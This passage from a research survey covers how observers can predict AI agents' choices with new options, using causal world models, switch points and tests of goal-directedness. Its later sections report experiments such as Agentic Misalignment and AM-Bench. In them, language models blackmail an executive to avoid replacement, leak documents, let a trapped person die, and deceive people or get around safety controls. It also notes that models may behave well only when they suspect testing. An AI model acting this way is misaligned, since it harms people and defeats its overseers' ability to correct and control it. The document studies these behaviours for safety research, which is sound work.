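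Current language models may make errors larger than 0.1. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests their predictions in simulated worlds with many agents. Most models did better than chance at predicting which way an intervention would push an outcome, but they often misjudged by how much. Among predictions with the right direction, 17–35% were more than twice the true effect in one group of tests, and up to 44% were in a group further from familiar conditions. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but not at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect. These are stated predictions, though, and a model may act on different beliefs. For a similar reason, Bellot and colleagues don't use what an AI says about its future choices.

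The AI may also be imperfect at choosing. If it detects only differences in utility above some threshold, the worst case for one treatment has to beat the best case for the other by at least that much to rule the other out. With a threshold of 0.1, the margin of 0.05 from the low-salt clinic would no longer rule out treatment 0. Some other AIs don't fit the framework at all. For example, an AI trained never to take an action it considers harmful doesn't simply maximise expected utility.

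The worst case may be unlikely, since the bounds treat contrived world models the same as natural ones. In model B, the second drug makes treatment 0 work and treatment 1 fail for every type of patient that treatment 0 was never seen to treat at that blood pressure. A trained network seems more likely to handle patients on the second drug like other patients with the same blood pressure, and so to choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that covering every possible model, without assigning probabilities, may be a limitation. They cite Bengio and colleagues, who weigh theories by how well they explain the data. But models A and B explain the data equally well, so any weighting would have to come from a prior view of which world models training tends to produce. The bounds are suited to someone who needs a guarantee, but someone who only needs a best guess could reasonably still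 predict treatment 1.

### When the objective is also uncertain

Everything so far assumes that the AI is trying to make patients recover. Training might instead have given it a proxy objective, such as getting patients to stop reporting symptoms. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, they can't use the record of recoveries to bound the preference gap.

Bellot and colleagues work out how much a partial link between the proxy and recovery would help. Suppose that when a patient with a given blood pressure recovers, the proxy also registers success at least 90% of the time, whichever treatment they had.

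```
Δ(1 over 0) ≥ 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64
Δ(0 over 1) ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82
```

The table compares this with other assumptions. The paper does not include the rows for a proxy that registers every recovery or for one that also registers failures, but they follow from the same reasoning.

| What the observer knows about the AI's objective | Lowest Δ(1 over 0) | Lowest Δ(0 over 1) |
|---|---|---|
| It is recovery itself | −0.40 | −0.80 |
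| It registers at least 90% of recoveries as successes and 90% of failures as failures | −0.46 | −0.82 |
| It registers every recovery as a success | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| It registers at least 90% of recoveries as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing | −1 | −1 |

Even if the proxy registers every recovery, the first limit stays at −0.6, well below the −0.4 for recovery itself, because the observer has assumed nothing about what the proxy registers when a treatment fails. For example, patients stop reporting symptoms when they recover, but also when they have given up on their doctor. An AI whose proxy is the absence of reported symptoms could count every failure of treatment 0 as a success.

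When the observer knows only how often the proxy registers recoveries, each limit is a share of the patients minus 1. It can never rise above zero, so no record, however favourable, could rule out a treatment. The paper's numbers don't show this effect, but a different example does. Suppose 90% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 in training, with treatment 1 working for all of them and treatment 0 for half. An observer who knew that the AI's objective was recovery could rule out treatment 0 by a margin of 0.35. If the observer knows only that the proxy registers 90% of recoveries, the limit is −0.19. Knowing that it also registers 90% of failures raises the limit to about 0.22. Predicting an AI with an uncertain objective therefore requires studying how that objective scores bad outcomes as well as good ones.

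The link between the proxy and recovery doesn't have to hold in the new conditions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, describes the result as covering only proxies that stay correlated with the intended objective after a change. The medical example seems to require less, because it uses the link only for patients whose blood pressure was already 1 and allows any outcome for the rest.

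The harder problem is how the observer would get a figure like 90%. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. Two objectives can meet that condition without agreeing on 90% of outcomes, or any other known share. The observer then has only the AI's choices as evidence.

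Those choices give some information about the AI's proxy. Suppose the AI could see blood pressure in training and always gave treatment 1 to patients with a reading of 1. Whatever its proxy is, treatment 1 must do at least as well on it as treatment 0 among those patients. This raises the lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 from −1 to −0.6, because the unseen 60% could still contribute −0.6. The choices can't raise the lowest gap above zero, because they show which treatment the AI prefers but not by how much, and many reward functions would explain the same choices.

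The record may also be unrepresentative. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if an AI can tell when people are testing it, good behaviour under test is compatible with several dispositions that would produce different behaviour elsewhere.

### Actions the agent has never tried

The second drug changes the patients, but the AI still chooses between the same two treatments. If the hospital added a third treatment, the AI would have a new action. Bellot and colleagues don't discuss new actions, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

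Grounding covers only decisions that were available in the training environment, and the bounds require data on each of them. There are no data on a treatment the AI has never given, so the AI's world model could assign that treatment any success rate from 0 to 1. Treatment 1 succeeds 60% of the time, so the AI's preference for the new treatment over treatment 1 could be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.4. The observer therefore can't predict whether the AI will use the new treatment, even if nothing else in the hospital has changed, the AI's objective is known and the record is unlimited.

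An action that works only through variables whose effects the agent has already learned is an exception. If an intervention influences an outcome only through certain variables, it is equivalent to an intervention on those variables. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) uses this equivalence to predict the results of new interventions if their effect on the intermediate variables is known.

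Suppose the hospital lets the AI prescribe the second drug itself, alongside treatment 1. How much an observer can say about what the AI expects depends on what the AI believes about the drug.

| New option | What the AI believes about it | Success rate it could expect |
|---|---|---|
| third treatment | unknown to the observer | 0 to 1 |
| second drug with treatment 1 | the drug does nothing except fix blood pressure at 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
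| second drug with treatment 1 | the same, and no hidden trait affects both blood pressure and recovery | 1 |

Treatment 1 alone succeeds 60% of the time, so the AI would certainly prescribe the drug in the last case and might or might not in the others. The middle case shows that we can't always predict the AI's choice just because the new action works through a familiar variable. The AI has seen plenty of patients with a blood pressure of 1, but never the effect of changing a patient's blood pressure.

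The same problem arises when researchers predict the effects of interventions in systems with no agent. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, note that past experiments usually don't determine the outcome of an untried combination of interventions without strong assumptions. They derive conditions on the system's structure under which the outcome can be worked out. Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot causal learning*, predict how a newly invented drug will affect a patient from the drug's attributes and the patient's history. Their method did better than strong baselines trained on data from the interventions being predicted. An AI might likewise judge a third treatment by its resemblance to others. To predict the AI's behavior on this basis, the observer would have to know which resemblances it relies on.

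Agents may also misjudge a new action that would help them. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes giving agents a simulator they could use to look ahead before acting. The agents hesitated to use it, and they over-analysed and misinterpreted its output.

An agent's response to a new observation is easier to predict than its response to a new action. Suppose the AI chose treatments in training without seeing patients' blood pressure, but its world model includes blood pressure. Grounding then determines what the AI believes about each treatment at each reading, because looking at a patient's blood pressure doesn't change how the patient responds. If the hospital starts showing the AI the readings, it will give treatment 1 to patients with a reading of 1. It will be indifferent between the treatments for the others, since each works for a third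 of them. If the hospital instead showed it a measurement that its world model has never included, its choices would be as hard to predict as they are with the third treatment.

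## Reading an agent's beliefs and goals from its choices in many environments

World models A and B fitted the same hospital record but led to opposite choices for patients on the second drug. An observer could find out which model the AI held by giving it such patients and seeing what it prescribed. A single choice shows only which treatment the AI prefers. By changing the situation in small steps and noting where the AI switches treatments, the observer can also learn how strong the preference is, and so what probability the AI is acting on.

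### Where the agent switches treatments

Levine explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works. Suppose an infection has two strains. Treatment 0 cures only strain 0, and treatment 1 cures only strain 1. The agent can't see which strain a patient has, and it values each cure at 1. The observer wants to know p, the probability the agent assigns to strain 0 in an unvaccinated patient.

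The observer first tells the AI that a supply failure has left everyone on a ward unvaccinated. The AI chooses treatment 0, so p is at least 0.5. The observer then describes a series of wards, in each of which a share q of the patients are ordinary unvaccinated people and the rest caught strain 1 in an outbreak. The AI can't tell the two groups apart.

```
chance that treatment 0 works = q × p
chance that treatment 1 works = 1 − q × p
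the two are equal when p = 1/(2q)
```

If the AI chooses treatment 0 whenever q is above 5/7 and treatment 1 whenever it is below, then p is 0.7. The observer can do the same for vaccinated patients. The AI gives them treatment 1, so the observer mixes in patients who certainly have strain 0. A switch at 5/9 shows that the AI gives strain 1 a probability of 0.9 and strain 0 a probability of 0.1. The AI therefore acts as if vaccination affects which strain people catch. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) uses the same probabilities in an abstract example, where the difference between 0.7 and 0.1 shows that the causal graph has an arrow.

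An observer can use these figures to predict how the AI would use an option it has never had. Suppose the hospital adds a broad treatment that cures both strains but has side effects, for a net value of 0.8. The AI should choose it for unvaccinated patients, whose best current treatment is worth 0.7, but not for vaccinated patients, whose best is worth 0.9. In the earlier hospital, the observer couldn't predict how the AI would use the third treatment because the observer didn't know what effects the AI expected it to have. Here the AI knows what the broad treatment does, and the treatment's value depends only on probabilities the observer has already recovered.

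The estimate of p is less precise if the agent is imperfect. If the AI sometimes picks a treatment that is up to 0.05 worse than the best one, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75. The observer can then conclude only that p is between about 0.67 and 0.74.

### From one probability to a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that enough switches of this kind reveal the whole causal model behind a decision. The theorem covers *local interventions*, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. Setting blood pressure to 1 and flipping everyone's reading are both local interventions. A mixture of local interventions is a random choice among several, with known probabilities, as in the mixed wards. The observer can also hide some of the agent's usual observations. The agent's *regret* in each situation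 is how far its expected utility falls below the highest that any policy could achieve there.

```
If an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions,
its policies determine a causal model P′ in which, for each relevant variable V,

|P′(V | parents of V) − P(V | parents of V)| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(0) = 0 and γ(δ) grows in proportion to δ when δ is small
```

The relevant variables are those that influence the utility, including ones the agent never observes. If the agent is optimal (δ = 0), its policies determine the graph and all the probabilities exactly. Otherwise, the recovered graph may omit arrows for weak influences, but every arrow it contains is real.

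The proof works backwards from the utility. The observer picks a variable that directly affects the utility, fixes all the others by intervention, and uses the agent's switch point to calculate the variable's probabilities. The observer then changes one of the fixed variables and repeats the calculation. If the first variable's probabilities change, an arrow runs to it from the variable the observer changed. Once the observer knows a variable's probabilities, they can use them to calculate its parents' probabilities, and continue to the edge of the graph.

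The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The observer knows the utility function and which variables exist.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so whatever it has to know here, it would also have to know if it had to detect the change itself.
- The decision doesn't affect any variable through which it could influence the utility. This holds for the grade predictor, but not for the recommender that changes its users' opinions.
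- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables. If one treatment cured everybody, the AI could always prescribe it and would reveal nothing.

Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" diagrams. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters. For example, a variable might change the spread of the utility but not its average, so an agent that maximises average utility has no reason to respond to it.

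Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: an approximate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret, even when an intervention replaces a variable's mechanism entirely and the utility function is a different function of the same variables. Together, the two results mean that adapting well to these changes requires the same information as a causal model of the environment. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where patients have all had a treatment with known side effects. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor, or a medical AI in the same position, has to know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how the diseases relate to their symptoms.

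So if the training data are compatible with arrows in either direction, as data from a single environment often are, no training method can guarantee low regret after every such change. The AI in the first hospital was trained on such data.

The researchers tested the recovery method on 1,000 random environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden binary variables. The method could recover the causal model from the choices of agents that weren't optimal.

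### Agents whose actions affect their surroundings

Most agents of interest change the world in ways that matter to their goals. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that such agents must also have learned the causal model of their environment if they can adapt to changes in it. Their earlier workshop paper describes an algorithm for recovering the model and illustrates the setting with an AI that controls a sprinkler. The AI sees what month it is and decides whether to water. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and watering make the grass wet. The AI scores points for wet grass and loses some for using water.

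This algorithm requires stronger assumptions than the one for agents that don't affect their surroundings. The agent has to be optimal, and the observer must already know which variables its decision directly affects and how. In the sprinkler example, the observer would have to know how watering and rain affect the grass, and could then learn how the month affects the rain. The second requirement is a serious restriction when predicting how an agent would use a new action, because the observer may not know the action's direct effects.

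The method can also recover a model of a system with several agents from the choices of one agent. The observer gives the other agents fixed policies, treats their decisions as chance nodes, and uses the recovered model to work out the best policy for each of them. But the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and twenty two-valued variables have more than a million combinations.

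The choice of test period matters too. Ceriscioli and Mohan imagine an agent that irrigates a farm all year. An observer who applied the algorithm to two days in the rainy season, when the soil is already soaked, would conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture. That conclusion would be a poor basis for predicting what the agent does in a drought.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) models an agent that doesn't know which change has taken place and so assigns probabilities to both the state of the world and the possible interventions. The agent's switch points would be harder to interpret, because they would depend on what it thinks has changed as well as what it thinks the change does. In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) proposes studying the causal beliefs of agents that aren't optimal, including which parts of their environment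 they consider safe to manipulate. That would directly help predict how they would use new options, but the research is still only planned.

### One environment and many goals

*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment the same and gives the agent different goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at once or eventually. The observer can chain simple goals into a sequence, whose length is the goal's *depth*. The observer can also let the agent choose between alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times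 the best possible chance.

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and an observer wants to know how often a push opens it. The observer asks the robot to commit to one of two goals for ten pushes, either having the door open more than r times or having it open at most r times. If each push has a 70% chance of opening the door, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%. A robot that knows this will choose "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. The observer can infer from this switch that a push opens the door between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, a switch at r = 70 would narrow the range to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

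The theorem extends this to agents that often fail. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's policy, then:

```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

In the door example, the error is at most 0.09 for an agent with a δ of 0.04 at depth 50. An agent with a δ of 0.9 succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, but if it can do that at depth 10,000, the error is at most 0.02. To have even a modest chance of completing a very long task, an agent has to know accurately what its actions do.

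The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If an action causes an accident one time in a hundred, the agent with a δ of 0.04 at depth 50 could give an estimate off by 0.02, twice the true probability. So an agent can be competent at fairly long tasks without knowing how often its actions cause rare accidents, and an observer may learn little from its choices about what it expects.

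A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. This may be a drawback of short-sighted designs like MONA, since an observer can learn less about an agent's world model from its performance when the agent has less need to plan ahead.

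The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour, some longer than others. They then measured the greatest depth, n, at which an agent's average shortfall from the best possible success rate was at most 4%. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They repeated the experiment ten times with different recordings. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This is encouraging, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

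The researchers state two main limits. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. It shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. A model reconstructed from the policy can still be useful for prediction, since it describes how the agent acts, however the agent works internally.

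The method also recovers the real environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it. To recover the beliefs with the same algorithm, we have to assume that the agent performs well according to its own world model, even if that model is inaccurate. This version seems more useful for predicting mistakes, but it assumes from the start that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it.

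An agent also needs less causal knowledge to succeed at every goal in one environment than to adapt to new environments. For example, if two variables always change together within a single time step, an agent that knows how likely each combination of their values is can plan perfectly without knowing which variable influences the other. So a medical AI that could reach any goal in its usual hospital might still be unpredictable when a second drug changes its patients' blood pressure.

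### When the goal is unknown

In all of these results, the observer knows the agent's goal. One can calculate a policy from a world model and a goal. The theorems above recover the world model from the policy and the goal, while *inverse reinforcement learning* recovers the goal from the policy and the world model.

If the observer is wrong about the goal, the recovered beliefs will also be wrong. In the infection example, a switch at q = 5/7 meant that the AI gave strain 0 a probability of 0.7. If the AI actually valued curing strain 0 twice as much as curing strain 1, the same switch would mean a probability of 0.47.

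The observer can separate the two explanations with a different series of wards, where the AI's choices don't depend on its own estimate. For each ward, the observer tells the AI that a share α of patients have strain 0 and the rest have strain 1. An AI that values both cures equally switches treatments at α = 1/2, and one that values curing strain 0 twice as much switches at α = 1/3. Once the observer knows how the AI values the cures, they can infer its belief from the switch at 5/7 in the earlier series. This works only if the AI accepts what the observer tells it and has the same goal throughout.

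The experiments with the mouse on ice identified which variable an agent cares about. Finding out how much it values each outcome is harder, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues classified the differences between reward functions that can't be detected from various kinds of behavioural data. Some differences never affect what the agent does. For example, its behaviour stays the same if every reward is doubled, or if it gets a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for leaving that cancels the bonus after discounting.

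Other differences cancel out only in a particular environment. If an action can have several results, an agent chooses it for its average reward, so the rewards for the individual results can vary without affecting its choice as long as the average stays the same. Suppose the robot can either push the sticky door or take a guaranteed reward of 5. The table shows three possible reward functions for pushing the door.

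| Reward if the door opens | Reward if it stays shut | Average if it opens 70% of the time | Average if it opens 95% of the time | Average if it opens 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 17 |

All three robots push the door when pushing opens it 70% of the time. The first wants it open, the second just likes pushing, and the third wants it to stay shut, but no record of their behaviour in this environment could distinguish them. The third robot stops pushing if someone oils the hinges so that the door opens 95% of the time, and the first stops if the hinges rust and it opens only 20% of the time.

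An observer who can choose the environments can therefore rule out reward functions quickly. Oiling and rusting the hinges would tell these three robots apart, but a door that opened 75% of the time would not, because all three would still push it. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that if the experimenter can create any transition probabilities, a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. If the experimenter has to choose from a fixed list of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to the best strategy.

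*General agents contain world models* points out the symmetry between this work and its own. One has to see the best policy in several environments to identify a reward function, and the best policy for several goals to identify the environment.

### Situations that nobody can test

These methods are circular. To predict what a medical AI would do for patients on a second drug, the observer needs to know what it does when someone changes patients' blood pressure, which is nearly the same question.

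This method isn't completely circular, because the observer can predict more than they have tested. The hospital didn't have to offer the broad treatment to find out when the AI would use it. The causal model that Richens and Everitt recover from local interventions also covers new utility functions and interventions that replace whole mechanisms. An observer could also use it to work out how an agent that adapts would respond to a new observation. The tests needn't always be exhaustive, since the proof for general agents uses only a small set of goals, although the theorem is stated for all of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that adapts to fewer changes would reveal part of the causal model, but they don't show which changes an observer would have to test for a given prediction. Bellot and colleagues' bounds on what an AI prefers partly fill this gap by showing how much each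 additional environment narrows the range.

The circularity matters most for dangerous options. An observer who wants to know whether an agent would disable its monitoring can't safely let it do so on a real system. The observer can describe or simulate the situation, but then the result depends on whether the agent believes the description or simulation. Suppose the medical AI values both cures equally but thinks there is a 20% chance that the stated share of strain 0 is false, in which case it expects the share to be the usual 70%. It will switch treatments at a stated share of 45% instead of 50%. An observer who assumed that it fully believed the stated share would conclude that it valued curing strain 0 about 22% more than curing strain 1. The error could be much larger for a capable language model that suspects it is being tested, and the observer might not know in which direction.

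The assumption of low regret also excludes some of the agents that observers most need to predict. An agent can have low regret in every environment only if it pursues the intended goal well in all of them. A system with a proxy objective will do badly in some environments, even if it does well throughout training. The network that collected surplus keys did well in mazes where keys were scarce and badly where they were plentiful. An observer who assumed it wanted to open chests might attribute its detours to a false belief that extra keys would open more chests. They would then expect it to stop collecting extra keys once it learned the truth, but it would probably continue.

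More recordings of ordinary use don't solve the problem. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three things that a model might predict:

- An environment model predicts what the agent will observe after any sequence of actions.
- An agent model predicts what the agent will do after any sequence of observations.
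- A joint model predicts only the actions and observations that occur when this agent interacts with this environment.

Their example has a hidden coin and an agent with two actions. One action flips the coin again and the other leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets an unreliable reading of which side is up. An agent that kept leaving the coin alone could become more and more certain which side is up, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But this agent never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, so a small, finite model predicts everything that happens between it and the coin. That model doesn't predict what the readings would be if the agent left the coin alone three or more times in a row.

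To predict what an agent would do with new options, an observer needs the agent model, which includes the agent's responses to observations it has never had. Recordings of ordinary use supply only the joint model. A model trained on them might predict the agent almost perfectly until the agent gets a new tool. Baltieri and colleagues offer a way to tell when someone is using such a model outside the interactions it covers, but their method doesn't supply the missing responses.

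Even where tests are safe, nobody knows how many would be needed. The recovery proof for causal models assumes that the observer can see an agent's exact policy in each situation, but a language model usually gives only one sampled answer at a time. Levine lists the number of samples needed as an open problem and suggests starting with two-variable diagrams.

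## Language-model agents given options beyond their training

A causal influence diagram predicts what an agent would do if it used all its knowledge and abilities to pursue its goal. A language model may not do this, so it may ignore a useful new tool even when the diagram has the right arrows and the right utility node. Poor results alone don't show that a model is failing to use its abilities, because they could equally come from a lack of skill.

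### Abilities that go unused

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two explanations. They call an agent *goal-directed* to the extent that it uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal. To measure this, they test each skill that a task requires on its own, simulate how well an agent that used all those skills fully would do, and compare the result with the agent's actual performance:

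```
goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-skill score − random score)
```

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the blocks on a table. Random pairs average 15 cm. Given how well the model measures blocks, its towers should average 16.2 cm, but they average 15.9 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random pairs divided by its expected gain, or 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds the best towers its measurements allow.

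The tower is the first of four tasks, all set in a text simulation with three to five blocks. In the second, the model knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the third, it must also build those towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and stray Wikipedia passages interrupt the work. The fourth combines all of these. The separate skills are estimating a height, thinking of possible arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best and carrying out a plan.

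The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, though even they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that involved measuring. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo carried out a given plan almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to devise the plan, which lowered their scores. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks.

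The problem is clearest in measuring. A single reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by 0.2 cm. Models can take unlimited readings without penalty, so a value-of-information analysis predicts that they will take many. Yet every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said that it should probably measure again, and went on to build a poor tower. Conversation length doesn't explain most of this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below what its skills allowed.

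Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short. If so, each reading carries a penalty that the diagram omits, and stopping early could be optimal. A low score therefore shows that a model isn't fully pursuing the goal in the prompt, though it may be pursuing some other goal well. The models are also old, and the tasks all involve stacking blocks, so the scores are weak evidence of how fully a current agent would exploit a new tool.

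### Mistaken beliefs and a useless key

An agent can also use its skills fully and still choose the wrong action because it is mistaken about where things are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B, a model with public weights, as it moved through text mazes towards a goal square. They trained *probes*, small classifiers applied to the model's internal activity, to reconstruct the positions of the model, the goal and the walls as the model represented them. They then worked out the best move on both this reconstructed map and the real one.

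On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. The share ranged from 37% in the densest mazes to 88% in fairly open ones. An observer who assumed that the model had an accurate map of the maze would have attributed these moves to a weak or different goal.

That 58% probably overstates the role of mistaken beliefs. In an open grid, one or two of the four moves bring the agent closer to any given square, so even a randomly drawn map would make many wrong moves look right. The probes located the agent and the goal only approximately, and the model's moves fitted the real maze (87%) better than the reconstructed one (82.5%). Changing the internal activity at a single layer didn't change what the model did, so nobody has shown that it uses the map the probes recovered to choose its moves.

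Some of the errors had nothing to do with the map. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the diagram no longer had a path from the key to the goal, but the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' maze network hoarded keys because of its own training, whereas Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B picked up a general association between keys and progress in games from text. An analyst who drew the diagram from the prompt would have no reason to include that association.

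### Blackmail as a test of incentives

The best-known experiment on harmful new options is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. A language model called Alex handles email at a fictional company and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that the company is changing to a global strategy, that an executive will replace Alex with another system at 5 p.m., and that the executive is having an affair. Several leading models of the time, when playing Alex, threatened to expose the affair in 80–96% of runs.

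The scenario contains two pressures, a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, and an experimenter can remove either one. If Alex wants what its prompt tells it to want, the four conditions look like this, with a gap where an arrow is missing:

```
both:              email → Alex stays or goes → American interests
conflict only:     email   Alex stays         → American interests
replacement only:  email → Alex stays or goes   American interests
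neither:           email   Alex stays           American interests
```

Without a planned replacement, Alex keeps its job whatever it sends. Without a goal conflict, a successor would serve American interests just as well, so it makes no difference to the goal who does the job. The gain from blackmail is a product:

```
gain = increase in Alex's chance of staying × (Alex's value to the goal − successor's value)
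```

If blackmail raises Alex's chance of staying from 0.1 to 0.7, and Alex is worth 1 to the goal while a successor would be worth 0.2, the gain from blackmail is (0.7 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48. Removing either pressure makes one of these factors zero. An agent whose only goal was to stay in service would have a different utility node, and would gain from blackmail whenever someone planned to replace it.

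*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* (2026) ran all four conditions on three smaller models, 100 times each:

| Condition | Incentive if Alex wants its stated goal | Incentive if Alex wants to stay in service | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | yes | yes | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| conflict only | no | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| replacement only | no | yes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
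| neither | no | no | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For Gemma and Ministral, the pattern fits the stated goal and not the desire to stay in service. Llama's 3% is too close to zero to tell which it fits. The diagram succeeded here, though with a little luck, because the conflict-only version leaves out a route by which Alex could use the affair to press the executive into dropping the global strategy. An analyst who included that route would have predicted a possible incentive in the conflict-only case too. Gemma mentioned using the affair in 90% of its conflict-only responses but never acted on it.

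The diagram is much worse at predicting how often a model will blackmail. An agent with a gain of 0.48 and no other concerns would blackmail every time, but Ministral used the leverage in only 18 of 100 responses, even though its reasoning mentioned it in about 99, according to an approximate keyword search. The obvious fix is to add a second utility node for the harm to the executive, so that Alex blackmails only if the gain outweighs this harm. The effects of changing the instructions support this fix. An instruction not to jeopardise human safety cut Ministral's blackmail rate from 18% to 8% and Gemma's from 28% to 15%, while three lines declaring all strategies acceptable raised the rates to 68% and 61%. The affair, the deadline and the successor were the same throughout, so the instructions presumably changed how much weight the models gave to the harm, or what they thought the company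 would tolerate. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, blackmailed once in 100 runs even with permission.

A sequel, *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), found a model that does not fit the stated-goal diagram. DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 72% of runs with both pressures and in 24% with the threat of replacement alone. These rates are compatible with either of two explanations. The model may value staying in service for its own sake, or it may have believed that a successor would do the job less well. In the second case, the diagram's utility node is right, but the model's beliefs about the world differ from those the diagram assumes.

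### Same incentive, different options

The sequel covered 22 models and added two harmful options. In one, the agent can leak confidential documents. In the other, the executive is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen, and the agent can cancel the call to emergency services.

The models' rates differed widely across the three scenarios, which suggests that the threat of replacement wasn't all that mattered. Gemma blackmailed in 28% of runs, leaked in 78% and let the executive die in 85%. Kimi K2.6 blackmailed in 71% and let the executive die in 4%. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed, probably because it couldn't carry out the plan coherently, but it leaked in 49%. The scenarios differ in their emails and tools as well as in the harm, so the harm alone may not explain the differences in rates. Even so, the results are a reason not to predict how a model will use one option from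 how it used another.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, varied the options more systematically. They wrote 35 scenarios set in seven industries, from finance to healthcare. Each contains a threat to the agent, such as a shutdown or the loss of a tool, and an opportunity to respond badly, such as deceiving someone or getting around a safety control. They ran each scenario 25 times per model, then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. Eight of their ten models had these rates of misaligned behaviour:

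| Model | Neither | Opportunity only | Threat only | Threat and opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3% | 34.5% | 34.9% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7% | 35.1% | 14.1% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3% | 31.2% | 9.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8% | 20.2% | 5.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5% | 18.1% | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
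| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A diagram in which the agent misbehaves only to escape a threat predicts no misbehaviour in the opportunity-only column. Yet most models that misbehaved elsewhere also did so there, and the two smallest GPT models did it slightly more often than when they faced a threat. Some of these opportunities may help the agent with its ordinary task, as gaming a score would, which gives it an incentive through a different path in the diagram. Others may involve no incentive. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model's reasoning showed that it noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that acting would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. Gemini 3 Flash met all four conditions in only 30% of responses but misbehaved in 54.6%, so in at least about a quarter of its responses it misbehaved without meeting all four.

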